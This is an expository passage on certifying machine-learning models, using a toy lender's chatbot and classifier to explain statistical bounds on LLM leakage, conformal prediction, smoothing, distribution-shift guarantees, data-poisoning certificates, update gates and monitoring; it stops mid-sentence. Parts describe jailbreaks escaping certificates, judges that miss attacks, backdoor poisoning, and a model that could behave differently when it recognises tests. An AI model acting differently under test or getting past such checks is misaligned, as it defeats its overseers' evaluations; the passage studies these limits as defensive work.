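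Suppose a prompt tries to extract a private email address. The model starts the address with probability 0.3, replies "unknown" and stops with probability 0.5, and begins some other reply with probability 0.2. If the check counts the start of the address as a leak, the probability of a leak is between 0.3 and 0.5. Extending the undecided branches narrows the bounds, much as splitting undecided boxes does for a small network.

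This requires a property that, once the beginning of a reply violates it, stays violated however the reply continues. "Never prints the address" is such a property, but "gives a balanced answer" is not, because a later sentence can restore the balance.

Chaudhary and colleagues used a tool of this kind, Beaver, on prompts that asked for email addresses from the Enron dataset, a public collection of company emails. Beaver's bounds hold with certainty for each prompt, but the certificate over D is statistical because it averages these bounds over 50 sampled prompts and adds a margin of error.

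Across ten specifications, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of leaking were 10% and 61% for a small Llama model, and 24% and 48% for a small Qwen model. But sampling one reply per prompt gave bounds of 1% and 6% for both models.

Both results can be right because they concern different distributions of replies. The tree covers everything the model could generate, while the sampled replies came from its default settings for choosing tokens. The 6% is the relevant number for a user of the default settings, but the 24% matters more if someone can change them. A specification for a language model therefore has to state how the model chooses its tokens.

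### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for the next case instead of bounding a failure rate. Suppose the lender's model predicts how much each borrower will repay, and the lender compares its predictions with what 99 past borrowers repaid. The lender sorts the 99 errors by size and finds that the 95th smallest is 1,200. For a new borrower, it reports the model's prediction plus or minus 1,200.

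If the new borrower comes from the same source as the others, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest old error. This holds for any model and any D. The method needs no formula for D, only *exchangeability*, which means that the order in which the borrowers arrive carries no information.

The 95% is an average over all borrowers. If 70% of them are advantaged, the range could be right for 98% of those and only 88% of the others. It is also an average over possible sets of 99 past borrowers, so the rate for a particular set can be below 95%.

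A language model's reply has no obvious margin of error, so researchers usually control a risk instead. They choose a confidence threshold, let the model answer only above it, and use a separate set of examples to show that the error rate stays below a limit. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses related methods to bound the risk of unsafe replies at a stated confidence level.

These guarantees are reliable but hard to obtain. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) evaluated 716 configurations at strict risk limits. The loosest of its three statistical bounds certified 51 of them and the tightest certified 80. Over five random repetitions, 1 of 409 configurations certified with the tightest bound exceeded its limit on test data, far fewer than the 10% the method allows. On a set of open questions that the models got wrong 80% of the time, the method certified nothing, even at a risk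 limit of 20%.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found much the same when small models stated their own confidence and deferred uncertain questions. Only three pairs of model and question set received a certificate at an error limit of 20%, and none did at 10%, although one model was wrong on only 8.1% of the test questions it answered. Clopper–Pearson needs about 700 answered questions to show that an error rate is below 10% when the observed rate is 8.1%, and more if the same data are also used to choose the threshold.

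The same paper tests a case where exchangeability fails. It applies thresholds set on ARC, a collection of school science questions, to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. With a limit of 20%, one Llama model had an error rate of about 50%. The best model exceeded the limit by only 1.3 percentage points, but the ARC data could not have guaranteed so small an excess.

### Randomised smoothing

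Neither kind of guarantee protects against someone who chooses the input. Randomised smoothing, which researchers developed for image classifiers in 2018 and 2019, does so for small changes. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each, and outputs the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability at least p, no change to the image of length less than

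R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (0.975 becomes 1.96), and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

The reason resembles the argument for private counts. Changing the image moves the centre of the noise, and a small move changes the probability of any event only slightly. The label's probability falls fastest when the boundary is flat and the image moves straight towards it. Even then, the image has to move by R before the probability falls to one half.

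The method estimates p by sampling, so the result is a statistical certificate. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, Clopper–Pearson gives p ≥ 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.62. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius rises only to 0.95.

Smoothing became attractive because it works on networks too large for bound propagation, but the radii are small. A photograph for VGGNet16 has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.62 spread evenly over them alters each value by less than half of one of the usual 255 brightness steps. The certificate also applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, and each new image needs thousands of runs.

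For text, the noise has to take another form, such as deleting or replacing random words. The guarantee then covers only changes to a limited number of words, but someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt.

Safety guarantees for single turns weaken over a conversation. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99, regardless of the earlier turns, all 20 turns of a conversation are safe with probability at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 200 turns, this bound falls to about 13%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) seeks tighter bounds by grouping similar stages of a conversation and tracking how the safety margin changes.

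### Attackers, judges and models that recognise tests

An attacker does not draw prompts from D. The lender's chatbot, like Java's absolute-value function, can be correctly certified to fail rarely, but anyone who learns a sentence that makes it promise a loan can use that sentence every time.

A claim about every prompt would exclude this, but Chaudhary and colleagues point out that such claims are easy to refute for language models, because failures are easy to construct. They instead put attacks into D, as the bias specification does. *Lumos* also describes an adaptive version of the conversation test. If the model refuses a question, the program moves to one further from the harmful goal, and if it complies, the program moves closer. This is more like a real attacker, but the certificate still covers only this strategy and these questions, so it doesn't apply to someone with a new kind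 of jailbreak.

The check can also be wrong. Text comparison works for multiple-choice answers, but judging whether a reply is safe usually takes another language model. *Lumos* treats the accuracy of such judges as a separate research problem, but that accuracy limits what the certificate can guarantee. Suppose the lender's staff read 300 random replies that the judge passed and find no promises. They can then say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the replies the judge passes contain a promise. Even if the judge passes three million replies, that bound stays at 1%, because the judge may have missed the same kind of failure each time.

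Sampling can also certify the judge. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for judges that block malicious inputs. It generates several candidate instructions for the judge and computes an upper bound on the share of attacks missed with each. The lowest of several bounds is more likely to be wrong than a single one, so the method divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and no misses among 300 attacks, the bound is 1.98% instead of 0.99%. A judge that blocks everything misses no attacks, so the method then tests the remaining candidates on an independent sample of harmless inputs. The sampled attacks still have to resemble those the judge faces in use.

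Finally, the interval assumes that the model responds to a prompt in the test as it would in use, which may not be true. Prompts from templates tend to look alike, and a model that responded differently to them could pass every test and fail with real applicants. Sampling would also miss the training service that switched to a leaking algorithm when it received a valid signature. Taking more samples doesn't help, because they all come from the test.

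The lender can avoid this by sampling real conversations after they have taken place. The chatbot then has nothing to recognise, and the lender doesn't have to write D. But a person or an automated judge has to read customers' conversations, and the lender gets its certificate only after the chatbot has talked to those customers.

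## Guarantees over many possible data distributions or training sets

A certificate based on this year's applicants does not cover next year's, and neither does a guaranteed bound computed for one exact distribution D. Wing wants the property P to hold for a class of distributions, limited to those that real phenomena could produce. The simplest class to work with is a total variation ball, which contains every distribution within total variation distance ε of a reference distribution. For any distribution in the ball, the probability of each event is within ε of its reference value.

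### When proportions change

Suppose the lender's retrained model approves 54% of disadvantaged applicants and 60% of advantaged ones, a demographic parity ratio of 0.90. If each group's distribution may shift by 0.02, the worst possible ratio is 0.52/0.62 = 0.84, so the model passes the 0.8 test throughout the ball. A model with rates of 48% and 60% has a ratio of exactly 0.80 and also passes on the reference distributions, but the same shifts could lower its ratio to 0.46/0.62 = 0.74. The ball contains these worst cases because replacing approved applicants who make up 2% of a group with refused ones, or the reverse, shifts the group's distribution by exactly 0.02.

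The lender can also ask how large a shift the first model tolerates. The inequality

(0.54 − ε)/(0.60 + ε) ≥ 0.8

holds up to ε = 0.033. This calculation uses only the two approval rates, so it works for a model of any size.

If the rates are estimated from samples, the sampling error adds to the shift. With 18,400 applicants per group, the lender knows each rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and the worst ratio for a shift of 0.02 becomes 0.51/0.63 = 0.81. With 2,050 per group, the error grows to 0.03 and the worst ratio is 0.49/0.65 = 0.75, which fails.

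The guarantee also depends on whether ε limits the shift in each group or in the whole population. If 30% of applicants are disadvantaged, a shift of 0.02 in the whole population can occur entirely among them. Their approval rate could then drop from 54% to 47.3%, which gives a ratio of 0.79.

### When values move

The Wasserstein distance, which suits shifts that move everyone a little, has a formal definition that uses couplings, like the privacy proofs. A coupling of P and Q generates two values together, X from P and X′ from Q, and the distance is the smallest average gap that any coupling achieves:

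W(P, Q) = min E[d(X, X′)].

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can check them one by one. A dual formula replaces this search with a search over a single number γ. For a loss ℓ and a radius ρ,

max { E_Q[ℓ(Z)] : W(P, Q) ≤ ρ } = min { γρ + E_P[φ_γ(Z)] : γ ≥ 0 },

where φ_γ(z) = max over z′ of { ℓ(z′) − γ · d(z, z′) }.

The left side is the highest average loss over the distributions in the ball. On the right, γ is the penalty for moving a data point by one unit of distance. φ_γ(z) is the largest value of the loss minus the penalty that an adversary can reach by moving the point z. The term γρ is the penalty for the total movement allowed.

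The toy lender with the 60,000 cut-off refuses 55% of disadvantaged applicants. Let the loss be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, let ρ be 1,000, and set the penalty γ to 0.1 per 1,000 of income. The increase in loss from moving an approved applicant down to the cut-off then exceeds the penalty only if they earn less than 70,000. Someone who earns 64,000 contributes 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to the average of φ_γ instead of 0. That average is 0.6125, and adding γρ = 0.1 gives an upper bound of 71.3% on the refusal rate. The lowest upper bound is 70.8%, at a γ of about 0.079. The model therefore approves at least 29.2% of disadvantaged applicants on every distribution in the ball.

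Any penalty γ gives a valid bound, so there is no need to find the best one. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) therefore fixes γ, averages φ_γ over the training sample, and obtains a certificate for every radius at once, up to a statistical error. The certificate is tightest at the radius equal to the average distance the adversary moves the points. In the toy example, a penalty of 0.1 leads to an average move of 625, and the bound of 67.5% is exact at that radius.

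Finding the worst z′ for a neural network is difficult, and a search that misses it underestimates φ_γ, so the result is no longer a guarantee. If the loss is smooth and the penalty for moving a point is γ times the squared distance, a large enough γ gives the objective a single peak, which gradient methods can find. But a large γ also keeps z′ close to the original point, so the certificate is tight only for small shifts.

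### How loose these bounds are

Even an exact bound for the ball can be very loose for a realistic shift. If every disadvantaged applicant earned 1,000 less, the toy model would approve 43.75% of them, down from 45%. Under the Wasserstein bound for the same distance, the approval rate could fall to 29.2%. That would happen only if everyone earning between 60,000 and about 72,600 dropped to exactly 60,000 and nobody else lost income. The ball includes this shift even though no ordinary wage cut would produce it.

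A simpler bound follows from the dual formula when the loss has a bounded slope. If γ equals the steepest slope, moving a point raises the loss by at most γ times the distance moved, so φ_γ equals the loss. The worst average is then at most the original average plus ρ times the steepest slope. If the lender's model produced a score that changed by at most 0.005 per 1,000 of income, an average move of 1,000 could change the mean score by at most 0.005. For a yes-or-no decision, the slope at the cut-off is infinite, so this bound is useless.

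In *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) try to bound a model's error in this way, using the slopes of the model and the loss. In their proof, they overlook that the true outcome also depends on the input. A model that predicts "default" for everyone has slope zero, so their bound implies that its error stays the same when incomes change. But if exactly the applicants with incomes above 40,000 repay, the model's error is the share of such applicants, which rises with incomes. A valid bound also needs a limit on how quickly the chance of repayment changes with income.

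*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) accounts for both distribution shift and sampling error. It gives a high-probability bound on the average loss when an adversary can move every test input by up to a fixed distance.

*Concave Certificates* (2026) bounds the gap between a model's average loss on its training sample and on the true distribution. Its bound depends on how sharply any model's loss can fluctuate and on the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution, whereas the usual bound depends on the number of samples and on how well the class of models can fit random noise. The number of samples does not appear in the new bound but still matters, because using the bound requires establishing that distance. With ten continuous attributes, halving the distance generally takes about a thousand times as many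 samples.

### Training a classifier to stay fair

The bounds so far apply to a finished model. In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng, Wing and colleagues (2020) instead train a classifier to be fair on a whole class of distributions, each of which is a set of weights on the training examples. The unfairness gap is the largest difference between two groups' weighted approval rates.

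An experiment on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, shows why this is necessary. An existing method for fair training produced a classifier with a gap of at most 0.02 on the original data but at least 0.2 on a reweighted version, although the distribution of each attribute looked almost the same. A data-validation rule that checks one column at a time would have missed the change.

The training method is a game between a learner and an adversary:

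1. The learner proposes a classifier.
2. The adversary looks for the weights that make its unfairness gap largest. The gap is not a linear function of the weights, because each approval rate divides by the group's total weight. The adversary therefore tries many possible values for these totals and solves a linear program for each.
3. If the gap exceeds the limit, the adversary adds a penalty for those weights, and the learner retrains with a separate cost for approving each example.
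4. After a fixed number of rounds, the output is a random mixture of all the learner's classifiers.

An outer game does the same for accuracy, with an adversary that reweights the data to raise the error. With n training examples, a number of rounds proportional to n/ε² in theory brings the gap to at most 2ε for every weighting.

Requiring a guarantee to cover every possible weighting is too strict, because some weightings describe populations that could never occur. For example, the adversary can put all the weight on one person from each group. The classifier must then approve any two people from different groups with nearly the same probability, so it must treat everybody nearly alike.

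The tests use a more sensible class, which keeps each group's total weight fixed and lets each person's weight change by at most a fraction ε. For a yes-or-no model, we can find the worst case by hand. With ε = 0.1 and original approval rates of 54% and 60%, the rates can move to 49.4% and 64%. The gap grows from 6 to 14.6 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates falls to 0.77.

Mandal and colleagues used four datasets:

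| Dataset | Examples | Outcome to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,020 | earns over $50,000 | gender |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | high rate of violent crime | majority white or not |
| Law School | 1,823 | passes the bar exam | white or not |
| COMPAS | 2,000 | reoffends | white or black |

They compared their classifier with three other methods for fair training and with ordinary logistic regression. On most datasets, its unfairness grew more slowly as ε increased. They tested both demographic parity and equalised odds, which compares the groups' error rates. The classifier's accuracy on the original, unweighted test data dropped by at most 5–10%. On the same data, its fairness differed little from that of the other methods, except on COMPAS, where the difference reached 12%.

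These results come from experiments and are not proven. The theory calls for on the order of n/ε² rounds, which is around 130,000 for about 1,300 training examples and ε = 0.1, but the experiments used 5 for demographic parity and 10 for equalised odds. The theory also assumes that the learner solves its retraining problem almost perfectly, which is NP-hard in general. Reweighting only changes the proportions of people already in the data, so it cannot represent a kind of applicant the lender has never seen.

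### Altered training sets and decision trees

Shifts can also affect the training data. A faulty source or an attacker may have altered some of the records, which is called data poisoning. Altering n of N records moves the distribution they define by at most n/N in total variation, but it also changes the model M, which is trained on those records. The property to prove is that the prediction for a given input would have been the same for every training set the attacker could have produced.

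Small changes to the training data can change a prediction. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) describes a handwritten 0 that a linear classifier would read as a 4 if two of thousands of training images had different labels. The paper's motivating example is a loan applicant who tampers with the training data to get approved.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents a tool, Antidote. It assumes that an attacker may have added up to n records, so the clean training set is the given one with up to n records removed.

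Their small example has 13 data points, which we can read as past borrowers with debts from 0 to 14. The best single question for a tree is whether the debt is at most 10. Seven of the nine borrowers within that limit repaid, and none of the four above it did. A new applicant with a debt of 5 is therefore predicted to repay. If up to two records are malicious, there are 92 possible clean training sets. For 1,000 records with ten malicious, there are about 10²³.

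Antidote avoids training on each set by working with counts. Whichever two records it removes, "at most 10" remains a best question. The share of repayers among the low-debt borrowers is lowest if both removed records are repayers (5/7 = 0.71) and highest if both are defaulters (7/7 = 1). It always exceeds one half, so the prediction is safe. For deeper trees, the tool works as follows:

1. Compute the range of possible scores for each question, and keep every question that could be the best for some clean training set.
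2. For each of these questions, keep only the records on the same side as the new applicant. The rest of the tree doesn't matter for this prediction.
3. Repeat down to the chosen depth, then bound the share of each class. If one class always wins, the prediction is robust.

When several questions remain after the first step, Antidote can merge the resulting sets of records or track them separately. Merging saves time but loses precision. In one example, merging two sets that might each be missing at most one record produces a set that might be missing up to five.

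The main test used 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens. For trees of depth 2, Antidote proved that 38 of 100 test predictions could not have changed if up to 64 training images, about 0.5%, were malicious. Each proof took about 800 seconds on average and covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ training sets. With black-and-white images and depth 3, Antidote proved 52 predictions robust in an average of 32 seconds when it tracked the sets separately, and 15 in an average of 0.7 seconds when it merged them. At depth 4, tracking the sets separately took 933 seconds on average.

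Antidote is sound but incomplete, and it proves robustness one prediction at a time, which does not show that the whole model is safe.

### Altered training sets and gradient descent

A neural network's parameters depend on every training step, so one altered record can affect everything that follows. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep an interval for each parameter that contains every value an attacker could have caused:

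1. Start each interval at the parameter's known initial value, with width zero.
2. For each batch, bound every example's gradient over all parameter values in the current intervals and all alterations the attacker may make.
3. For each parameter separately, assume that the attacker alters the n examples that would move it furthest. This gives a lowest and a highest average gradient.
4. Update both ends of the interval with these gradients.

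After training, the tool bounds the network's output over all the parameter intervals. If the same class scores highest throughout, the prediction is robust. An attacker who can insert arbitrary records could produce arbitrarily large gradients, so training must clip gradients in this case, as DP-SGD does.

The intervals can grow much faster than the attacker's real influence. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is its prediction for everyone. θ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and each batch has ten labels equal to 1. The gradient is θ minus the average label. If the attacker can change one label per batch by up to 0.5, the average label lies between 0.95 and 1.05, and after one step θ lies between 0.095 and 0.105. The table compares the width of θ's reachable range with the width of the computed interval.

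| Steps | Real width | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.159 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 11.6 |

In real training, a high θ leads to a smaller next step, which corrects part of the attacker's effect. The interval method combines the highest θ with the gradient computed at the lowest θ, so it leaves out this correction. Sosnin and colleagues therefore note that useful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

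In one experiment, they fine-tuned the last layer of a classifier that labels retinal scans as normal or abnormal. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing a disease the original model had not seen. The certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. In a test on a two-dimensional toy dataset, altering 5 labels per batch widened the bounds about as much as slightly altering 200 inputs.

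The analysis typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the analysis to differential privacy and to unlearning, which removes the influence of particular records from a model.

Exact answers are possible only for tiny problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the alterations to the training data, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Its solution gives both the worst possible attack and an exact guarantee. All the models tested had a single linear layer. On a dataset of 100 training points, the solver proved its answer optimal within an hour only when fewer than six labels were changed, though it still gave a valid bound for more changes. On these small datasets, the earlier interval methods certified an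 accuracy of 0%.

Another approach changes the training to make the proof easier. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote. Adding or removing a record affects only one part and therefore only one vote. If 1,600 of 3,000 models vote to approve an applicant and 1,400 vote to refuse, adding or removing up to 99 records cannot reverse the result. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues compared their interval method with this approach on handwritten digits with changed labels, and the interval method never did better. However, Deep Partition Aggregation requires training thousands of models, and its guarantee covers only their combined vote, not a single network that the lender has already trained.

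Defending against attacks with a hidden trigger requires a stronger guarantee, because the attacker alters both the training data and the later input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses this case with a family of distance measures that includes total variation.

### Who chooses the radius

All these guarantees depend on a number that someone has to supply, whether ε, ρ or n. Gokavarapu and colleagues allow a radius to be either chosen by a designer or estimated from samples with a stated confidence. Estimation is rarely realistic for data with many attributes because it takes too many samples, so in practice the designer usually chooses the radius.

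The lender has a reason to choose a small ball, since the model can pass the check more easily. Reporting the largest shift the model tolerates, 0.033 in the first example, would be more informative. The lender could compare that figure with how far the model's approval rates move when it is run on applications from earlier years. If they never moved by more than 0.01 from one year to the next, 0.033 leaves some margin, though perhaps not enough for a recession or a marketing campaign that attracts different customers.

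The evidence on fairness lacks this comparison. Mandal and colleagues created their shifts by reweighting test data rather than comparing two real populations, so their results don't show which ε a real change would require. A shift outside the ball also isn't necessarily harmful. The 5,000 rise in disadvantaged applicants' incomes moved their distribution by 0.0625, almost twice the tolerated shift, but it raised their approval rate.

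A Wasserstein radius also needs a unit. If applicants differ in both income and age, someone has to decide how many years of age count as much as a difference of 1,000 in income, and a different choice gives a different ball. For changes such as fog, a generative model can define the set of inputs instead.

The number of altered records is easier to interpret. If the lender bought 64 records from a broker it doesn't trust, it can set n to 64. For data collected from the web, nobody knows the right n, and attacks that alter less than 1% of a training set can do serious damage.

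Faults in the lender's own systems can affect far more records than that. The fault that deleted every income below 26,000 removed 12.5% of disadvantaged applicants and 6% of advantaged ones. Antidote would not cover this fault at any n, because its guarantee allows for added records but not missing ones.

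## Models that change after deployment

A guarantee over a ball of distributions lets the lender keep its model while the applicants change. Most lenders will also retrain the model, and sometimes they change what they require of it. Any part of the claim D, M ⊨ P can therefore change after deployment:

- *Data drift* changes D. A proof for every input stays valid, because it never depended on D. A guaranteed bound needs new probabilities, though a tool can keep its verdicts on individual boxes. A statistical certificate no longer applies.
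- *A model update* changes M. All three kinds of claim lapse, because they concern the old function.
- *A revised specification* changes P. If the lender lowers the required demographic parity ratio from 0.8 to 0.75, an old proof still suffices. If it raises the requirement to 0.85, it needs a new one.

A small update can break a property that was proved for the original network. The example network approves applicants if ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.1) ≥ 1, and interval arithmetic proved that it approves everyone with x₁ from 0.75 to 1 and x₂ from 0.5 to 0.75. If retraining changes the 0.1 to 0.3, an applicant with x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = 0.5 scores 0.95, and the network rejects them. The original proof established a margin of 0.15, so the property would survive any update that changes the output by less than that. Showing that an update is this small requires analyzing the new version.

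### Reusing the old proof

Branch and bound leaves a record that can shorten this analysis. When a tool splits on the signs of values inside a network, its splits form a tree. At each leaf, the bounds were tight enough to prove the property, and at every other node they were not. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, present IVAN, which uses the tree from version 1 to check version 2:

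1. Verify version 1, and record how much each split improved the bounds.
2. Remove the splits that helped little, along with one of the two branches below each.
3. Compute new bounds for version 2 at each leaf of the shortened tree.
4. If the bounds at a leaf are inconclusive, split it further, giving preference to splits that worked well on version 1.

The old tree only determines where to split. The leaves together cover every input, and the tool checks each leaf on the new network, so an outdated tree can slow verification but can't produce a false proof. In the paper's small example, verifying version 2 from scratch takes nine bound computations. Starting from the old leaves takes five, and removing one weak split reduces this to three.

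The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than starting from scratch. Values below 1 mean it was slower. The first two columns of results are for a common kind of update, in which engineers round the weights to make a network run faster. The others are for a stress test that randomly changes every weight.

| Network | Rounded to 16 bits | Rounded to 8 bits | Weights changed by 2% | Weights changed by 10% |
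|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.05 |

On the aircraft-collision networks, IVAN was 9.5 times faster after rounding to 16 bits and 3.1 times faster after rounding to 8. The speedup was largest on hard proofs. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds because IVAN cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28.

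The old and new networks must have the same architecture. If only the last layer changes, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree still works as long as the weights move by less than the smallest margin at any leaf divided by the largest possible input to that layer. If the lender retrains the network from a new random start, it will probably share too little with the old network for the old tree to help.

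*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directs the search towards the parts of the tree most likely to contain a counterexample. Its tool, Olive, outperforms IVAN when version 2 violates the property and does about as well when version 2 satisfies it.

A tool can also reuse work when the specification changes and the network stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) records combinations of signs that cannot occur together in any violation. A combination ruled out over a region of inputs is also ruled out over any part of that region, so the record stays valid when the specification narrows. Reusing it made a series of related proofs up to 1.9 times faster. The record doesn't carry over to a wider region or a new network.

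Another method stores a *template*, a box of values at a middle layer from which the tool has already proved the property. If a new question leads to values inside that box, the tool can skip the remaining layers. A template after layer 2 of 7 that covers 60% of the questions saves at most 0.6 · 5/7 = 43% of the work. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) found that the real gain varies widely with the network and its training. A template must allow for every neuron whose sign is uncertain in any of the questions it covers. If these neurons differ from question to question, the template becomes too loose to prove anything. The paper's method decides whether to use templates and where to place them, and was on average 1.13 times faster than the earlier method.

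### A gate for updates

All these methods help only if a tool could verify version 1 in the first place. For larger models, the lender can test each update on samples and deploy it only if it passes. *Seldonian algorithms* build such a test into training. The original proposal, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), asks the user for a function g that is positive when the model behaves badly, and for the largest acceptable probability δ of returning a bad model. Training then works as follows:

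1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate model.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that is wrong with probability at most δ.
4. If the bound is at most zero, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

For demographic parity, the lender can set g to 0.8 times the advantaged group's approval rate minus the disadvantaged group's rate. Suppose a candidate approves 60% of the advantaged group and 54% of the disadvantaged group in the second part of the data, so the estimate of g is −0.06. With 1,000 applicants from each group and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.043 on each rate. The upper bound on g is then −0.06 + 1.8 · 0.043 = 0.017, which is above zero, so the algorithm returns no model. The candidate would pass at the same rates with about 1,660 applicants per group.

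"No Solution Found" can therefore result from too little data, even when the candidate is fair. The lender then keeps its old model, which drift may have made unfair.

Each constraint has its own δ. With five constraints at 95% confidence each, the guaranteed confidence that all five hold is only 75%, unless the user divides the allowed error among them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same steps when fine-tuning language models on human preferences. Here g measures the expected harmfulness of the model's replies, so the guarantee depends on how well the harm score matches real harm.

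*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model someone else has already trained. The lender could still use the test in step 3 on a vendor's update, because the test needs only a fixed model and fresh data, but the test can only accept or refuse the whole update. The paper's method instead rejects some of the model's outputs, which can make an otherwise unsafe model safe enough to use.

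### An error budget for endless updates

As with the lender's twenty bad models, the chance that at least one bad update passes grows with every test. To limit the error over the model's whole life, the lender can divide a total of 0.05 among all future updates. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, it can allow update t an error of

δₜ = 0.05 · 6/(π²t²),

and these errors add up to exactly 0.05, however many updates follow. To show that the failure rate is below 1% from a test without failures, the lender then needs ln δₜ / ln 0.99 samples. Another way to divide the error is to halve it each time, so that update t gets 0.05/2ᵗ. The table compares the two.

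| Update | Error allowed by 1/t² rule | Fresh samples | Fresh samples if the error halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 348 | 368 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 486 | 437 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 806 | 988 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 1,265 | 7,195 |

Under the 1/t² rule, the requirement grows so slowly that the lender can keep testing for decades. Rejected updates count too, because each test is another chance to accept a bad model.

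The bigger problem is that later tests reject more good models. An update with a true failure rate of 0.2% has about a 50% chance of passing the first test with no failures, but only a 20% chance of passing the tenth. The lender can allow a few failures instead of none, but the test then needs more samples.

Each new version must be tested on fresh samples. Suppose version 1 fails on 5% of applicants, and a test on 300 of them finds 15 failures. The developer adds an exception for each of these 15 people. Version 2 then passes the same test with no failures, although it still fails on about 5% of new applicants. Trying many versions and keeping the one with the best test result has a similar but slower effect, even if nobody intends to cheat.

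The damage comes from what the developer learns about the test set. If the developer never sees the data and is told only "pass" or "fail", there are at most 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of results before update 10, so the developer could submit at most 512 different versions as that update. Dividing δ₁₀ by 512 allows for all of them and raises the requirement from 806 samples to 1,427. One secret set of that size would serve all ten updates, whereas fresh samples for each would add up to 6,486. But if the applicant population drifts for a year, passing a test on the secret set certifies the model only for last year's applicants.

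### Monitoring a model in use

A monitor checks a running system against a specification. If the specification concerns rates, the monitor needs many observations and rechecks the result after each one.

Checking results repeatedly as they arrive invalidates ordinary confidence intervals, which hold only at a sample size fixed in advance. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) simulates a process that succeeds 89.9% of the time but is required to reach 90%. A standard test, repeated as the outcomes came in, wrongly accepted the process in 190 of 1,000 runs, because a lucky streak at any point was enough to pass.

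A *confidence sequence* gives an interval for every sample size, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of them are correct. The monitor can therefore look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. Lanotte builds the lower ends from the error budget above, divided over sample sizes instead of updates. After q outcomes with an observed success rate p̂, the lower bound is

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ_q)/(2q)), where δ_q = 6δ/(π²q²).

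In the simulation, this rule never accepted the 89.9% process, but when the true success rate was 98%, it took a median of 1,461 outcomes to show that the rate was at least 90%. An exact test with the same budget took 240, but it assumes that outcomes are independent and equally likely to succeed. Lanotte's bound allows the chance of success to depend on earlier outcomes.

A fairness monitor for the lender can apply the same formula to each group's approval rate, without repayment records. Suppose 1,500 people from each group apply every month, and the model approves 45% of disadvantaged and 60% of advantaged applicants. The monitor splits a total error probability of 5% among upper and lower bounds for both rates. It can report a violation once the bounds are within about 0.0167 of each rate, because the highest ratio they allow is then 0.467/0.583 = 0.8.

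If the monitor updates its bounds after every applicant, it needs about 47,600 applicants per group, or almost 32 months, to report the violation. If it checks only once a month, it divides its allowed error probability among far fewer checks and can report the violation after 12 months. Bounds that assume independent decisions would be tighter, but a ratio of 0.75 is hard to distinguish quickly from 0.8 with any method.

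An average over the whole past also responds slowly to drift. Suppose the model approves 54% of disadvantaged applicants for two years, a ratio of 0.90, and 45% after that. The average since deployment takes another four years to fall to 48%, where the ratio is 0.8. A monitor that uses only recent applicants reacts sooner, but it has fewer samples and must allow for the chance of error in each new window.

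### From an alarm to an action

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use a recent window to decide what to do about drift. Their system, Drift2Act, works in four steps:

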